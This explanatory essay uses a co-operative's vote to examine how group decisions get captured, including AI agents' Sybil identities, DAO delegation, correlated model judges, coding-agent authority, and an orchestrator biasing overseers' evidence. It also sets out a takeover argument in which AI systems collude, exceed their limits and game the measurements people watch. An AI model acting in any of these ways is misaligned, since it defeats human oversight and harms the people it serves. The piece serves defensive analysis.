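A chair who can't choose the voting rule may still choose the order of the votes. Suppose the co-operative has a grant to spend on the roof, the kitchen or its savings. Three members rank them in that order. Three others prefer the kitchen, then savings, then the roof. The last two prefer savings, then the roof, then the kitchen. In votes between two options, the roof beats the kitchen five to three, the kitchen beats savings six to two, and savings beat the roof five to three.

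If the members vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore get any result she wants by choosing which option to hold back. She can also change the result by striking an option off the list. In the table of Friday ratings, adding up the scores gives the evening to prayer, but if the chair rules prayer out of order, events beat the shared evening by 33 to 32.

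Access to the agenda is also uneven in DAOs, the blockchain organisations that vote with tokens. Madhwal and colleagues note that requiring proposers to hold many votes keeps out spam but makes the agenda depend on wealthy holders and established delegates. Even with a lower requirement, moderators and well-known delegates still influence which ideas get through the earlier discussion. In the co-operative, any three members could be allowed to add an item or an option, and a lottery could set the order of votes.

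### Adding voters

The five could also admit new members. If selling the common room takes seven votes, the three are protected while the co-operative has eight members, but the five could reach seven votes by admitting two friends who favour the sale. A rule that requires seven-eighths of all members is much harder to get around, because the five would need 16 new allies to reach 21 votes out of 24.

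Registering 16 software agents may take a few seconds, far less work than recruiting 16 neighbours. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and has them vouch for one another, so that a stranger checking its reputation sees many satisfied partners. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Running many agents isn't an attack in itself, but a vote on Moltbook that counted agents would be a poor measure of what people want.

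The remedies Reid and colleagues list include proof of personhood, which gives each person at most one basic credential, and a visible link from every agent to its principal. Software can also look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. The first two remedies depend on whoever issues the credentials, who could refuse one to a rival or issue extras to friends. The co-operative hardly has this problem, since the neighbours know one another and can give each member one vote however many agents she runs, but it would when checking an unknown buyer's reputation.

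### Gathering delegated votes

In most DAOs, token holders can also delegate their votes to a representative, which saves them from studying every proposal. Madhwal and colleagues measured how these votes were distributed in 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of the delegated votes, the five largest held 89% and the ten largest held 98%.

They also compared these holdings with each DAO's quorum, the number of votes that must be cast for a decision to count. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegates together could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In 11 others, all the delegated votes together fell short of the quorum, so the DAO could not decide anything unless more holders delegated their votes.

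Concentration does not prove capture, because a delegate who meets the quorum still has to win the vote, and large delegates may disagree with one another. The data don't show that any of them acted against the people whose votes they held. However, one person may control several addresses, which would make the true concentration higher than the figures suggest.

But a delegate with 42% of the delegated votes can decide the outcome when few others vote. Outvoting that delegate would take more than 72% of the remaining delegated votes, all cast the other way. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals were only about 4% of all tokens, including undelegated ones.

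A few busy neighbours could create the same situation. If three members let the chair vote for them, she has four of the eight votes. If the quorum is four votes and decisions need a majority of those cast, she can hold a valid meeting and pass decisions by herself. The co-operative could prevent this by counting people instead of votes towards the quorum, letting each member cast at most one other member's vote, and ending each delegation after one meeting.

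### Many agents with one voice

Agents that share a model may add very little to a decision, even if they have different names. Eight copies can still represent eight members faithfully because each receives different instructions, but a supplier that changes the model changes all eight votes at once. When the copies judge a question of fact, their agreement is weak evidence. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from one model, and even at 0.53, eight copies are worth fewer than two independent judges.

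Using different companies' models helps less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about 9% of cases. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who were often divided, so some shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

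A majority of models can also outvote a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Shared sources cause a similar problem. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had agents write reports on artificial documents and combined the reports as if each were independent evidence. The combined estimate's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same source, because the range became far too narrow. Reports from 16 separate sources did not cause this problem. If the events group paid for one survey showing that nobody uses the room for prayer, and eight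 agents each summarised it, the summaries would together give the members only one survey's worth of evidence.

### Replicating authority and separating it

Adding agents can also make capture easier. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) distinguish between replicating authority, where the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, and separating it, where both agents must now take part.

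Suppose three agents can sign the sale, and a dishonest buyer has a 5% chance of tricking each one, independently of the others. If any of them can sign alone, the buyer succeeds about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If all three must sign, the buyer succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But if the three are copies of one model, and a trick that works on one works on all of them, the chance is 5% under either rule.

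Chen and colleagues measured authority in 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its authority is its average score over all 599 outcomes.

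When OpenAI's Codex asks for approval, its main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its authority is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.76.

The helper agents it creates have the same authority, so ten helpers would be ten more agents able to achieve those 318 outcomes alone. With full access, the main agent and every helper can achieve all 599 without the user. In OpenCode, another coding agent, even a helper meant for exploring code had as much authority as the main agent.

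Adding a reviewer had the opposite effect in Google's Gemini CLI. In its default mode, an AI reviewer raised the average number of participants needed for an outcome from 1.9 to 2.8, without changing which outcomes were possible. But the measure counts every reviewer as a full participant, however careless or dependent, even one that approves everything. The method is still useful because it identifies who could do the damage alone, which a list of job titles doesn't show.

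### What the overseers see

Overseers can be honest and independent but still reach the wrong conclusion if someone else chooses their evidence. The orchestrator could leave out the prayer group's complaints, or bury three of them among 10,000 routine messages. It could also pass on one complaint from the events group about prayer in 20 different wordings, so that it looks like 20 complaints.

Software that removes duplicates may miss this. Bara tested a method that estimates the number of separate sources by grouping similar reports. Changing only how the reports presented the evidence shifted the estimate by about 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04. Reports should therefore include a record of where their evidence came from. The people who keep that record could falsify it, so an overseer should sometimes contact the original source.

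In open environments, agents may shape the evidence other agents see. Reid and colleagues describe "substrate capture", a feedback loop in which some agents gain influence over shared infrastructure, such as reputation scores or tool directories, and use it to strengthen their position. They say nobody has yet observed this at scale. They also cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, so an attacker may not need to control the infrastructure.

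### Whether plural arrangements can last

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed a society with many limited AI systems instead of one that runs everything. Each would look after a particular community or place, like the local guardian spirits called *kami* in Japan's Shinto tradition. Each would also have a capped budget and scope, so the AI that looks after a river would have no authority over the forest. Communities would write and revise their own AI's rules, and federations would handle disputes between them.

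A critic from the AI safety field doubts that such an arrangement would last. Systems that seek power tend to gain it, so even a few that exceed their limits could come to dominate. As AI systems improve one another, people would lose the ability to steer them and become easy to manipulate. The most capable systems could then agree to pursue a blend of their goals, because they would all gain more from bargaining than from fighting. People would have little to offer, so the systems could leave them out. The many AIs would in effect become one, which would no longer need the communities they had served.

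This objection is stronger than the worry that one group might rig a vote, because every system could follow its formal rules until the balance of power had shifted. The critic expects that if a rule required each AI to look after people, competition would favour the one that used the fewest resources to do so.

Such an advantage could build up over time. Suppose two systems start equal, but one grows by 10% a month and the other by 9% because it spends part of its gains on people. After ten years, the first is about three times as large. The second has also grown enormously, so the result depends on whether the first can use its lead to push the second aside.

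Tang gives several answers. Designers can limit each system's purpose and resources so that more capable systems don't develop open-ended ambitions. Societies can invest in technologies that favour defence over attack, which would make co-operation the better strategy. Public measurements of how communities are faring would reveal a drift away from what people want. Tang also points to the Montreal Protocol, in which governments committed, before alternatives were commercially ready, to phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals.

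The critic replies that those chemicals mattered far less to the economy than AI does, and that companies profit from giving AI systems fewer limits. A capable system could also learn to produce good measurements while people's lives got worse. These are good replies, but the overall argument is a prediction about systems much more capable than people, and no experiment tests it. Another participant in the debate questioned how quickly systems would abandon their limits, and suggested that access to human institutions could give them a reason to keep to the rules. Agents in the Hierarchical Game offered private deals for votes but broke many of them.

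Tang accepts that a system that stops caring for people will eventually win if nobody can punish it, and the critic accepts that a society able to recognise an unsafe next step and refuse to take it would have succeeded. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could detect and stop a violator in time. Taiwan's experience doesn't settle this, because its online consultations helped people find common ground on issues such as Uber's arrival but didn't involve AI systems with abilities beyond those of the participants.

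Rules for groups of agents should therefore not rely only on the agents to restrain one another. In the co-operative, a person should give the final signature on a sale, using a key that no agent can use. This would stop agents from completing the sale by agreement among themselves, though it would not protect the members from an agent that could persuade anyone of anything.

### Defences, and who can capture them

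Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation. For example, the team that tunes agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting misconduct. In the co-operative, the events group could run the orchestrator while someone else checked the orchestrator's summaries. But if the events group appoints the checker, pays her and supplies her records, the roles are separate in name only. The prayer group should appoint her, and she should receive the blind first votes directly from the members' agents.

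She might favour the prayer group in turn. This matters less if she can publish her findings and request a short pause but cannot change the schedule.

An outside auditor has less at stake in a quarrel over Fridays, which is why Idowu and colleagues also propose independent audits. Similarly, construction projects sometimes have an outside observer sit in on the evaluation of bids to make sure nobody makes a side deal. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, and one who uses the orchestrator's model may miss the same things the orchestrator does. An auditor for the co-operative could avoid relying on either the logs or the model by phoning three members and asking what they had told their agents.

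An expiry date ends a power without anyone having to prove misuse. Madhwal and colleagues list duration and revocability among the features that determine how well an organisation controls its emergency powers. But whoever controls renewal can capture this defence. If five votes can renew the chair's right to edit the orchestrator's instructions, the events group can keep renewing it. An expiry date can also be used against a minority. If every rule lapsed after a year, the three would have to win back their protection against the sale from the five people it restrains. Powers should therefore expire, but protections should stay in force until the members repeal them by the vote needed to override them.

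Random selection makes it hard to know whom to bribe. Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits to those triggered by warning signs, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect a check. Suppose an auditor picks five of the year's 52 weekly summaries at random. If the orchestrator has distorted 20 of them, she has a 92% chance of picking at least one, but if it has distorted only three, the chance is 27%. Random audits are therefore better at catching a lasting bias than a single decisive lie, so the co-operative should always audit the summary that precedes a vote on the sale.

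The person who runs the draw can capture it. If three of the eight members are chosen by lot, the panel has an 18% chance of including nobody from the prayer group. A chair who can quietly redraw up to four times raises that chance to 63%. She could also shrink the pool, for example by excusing anyone who is busy on Fridays. The members could fix the pool in advance and use the numbers from a named future national lottery draw, so that anyone could check the result.
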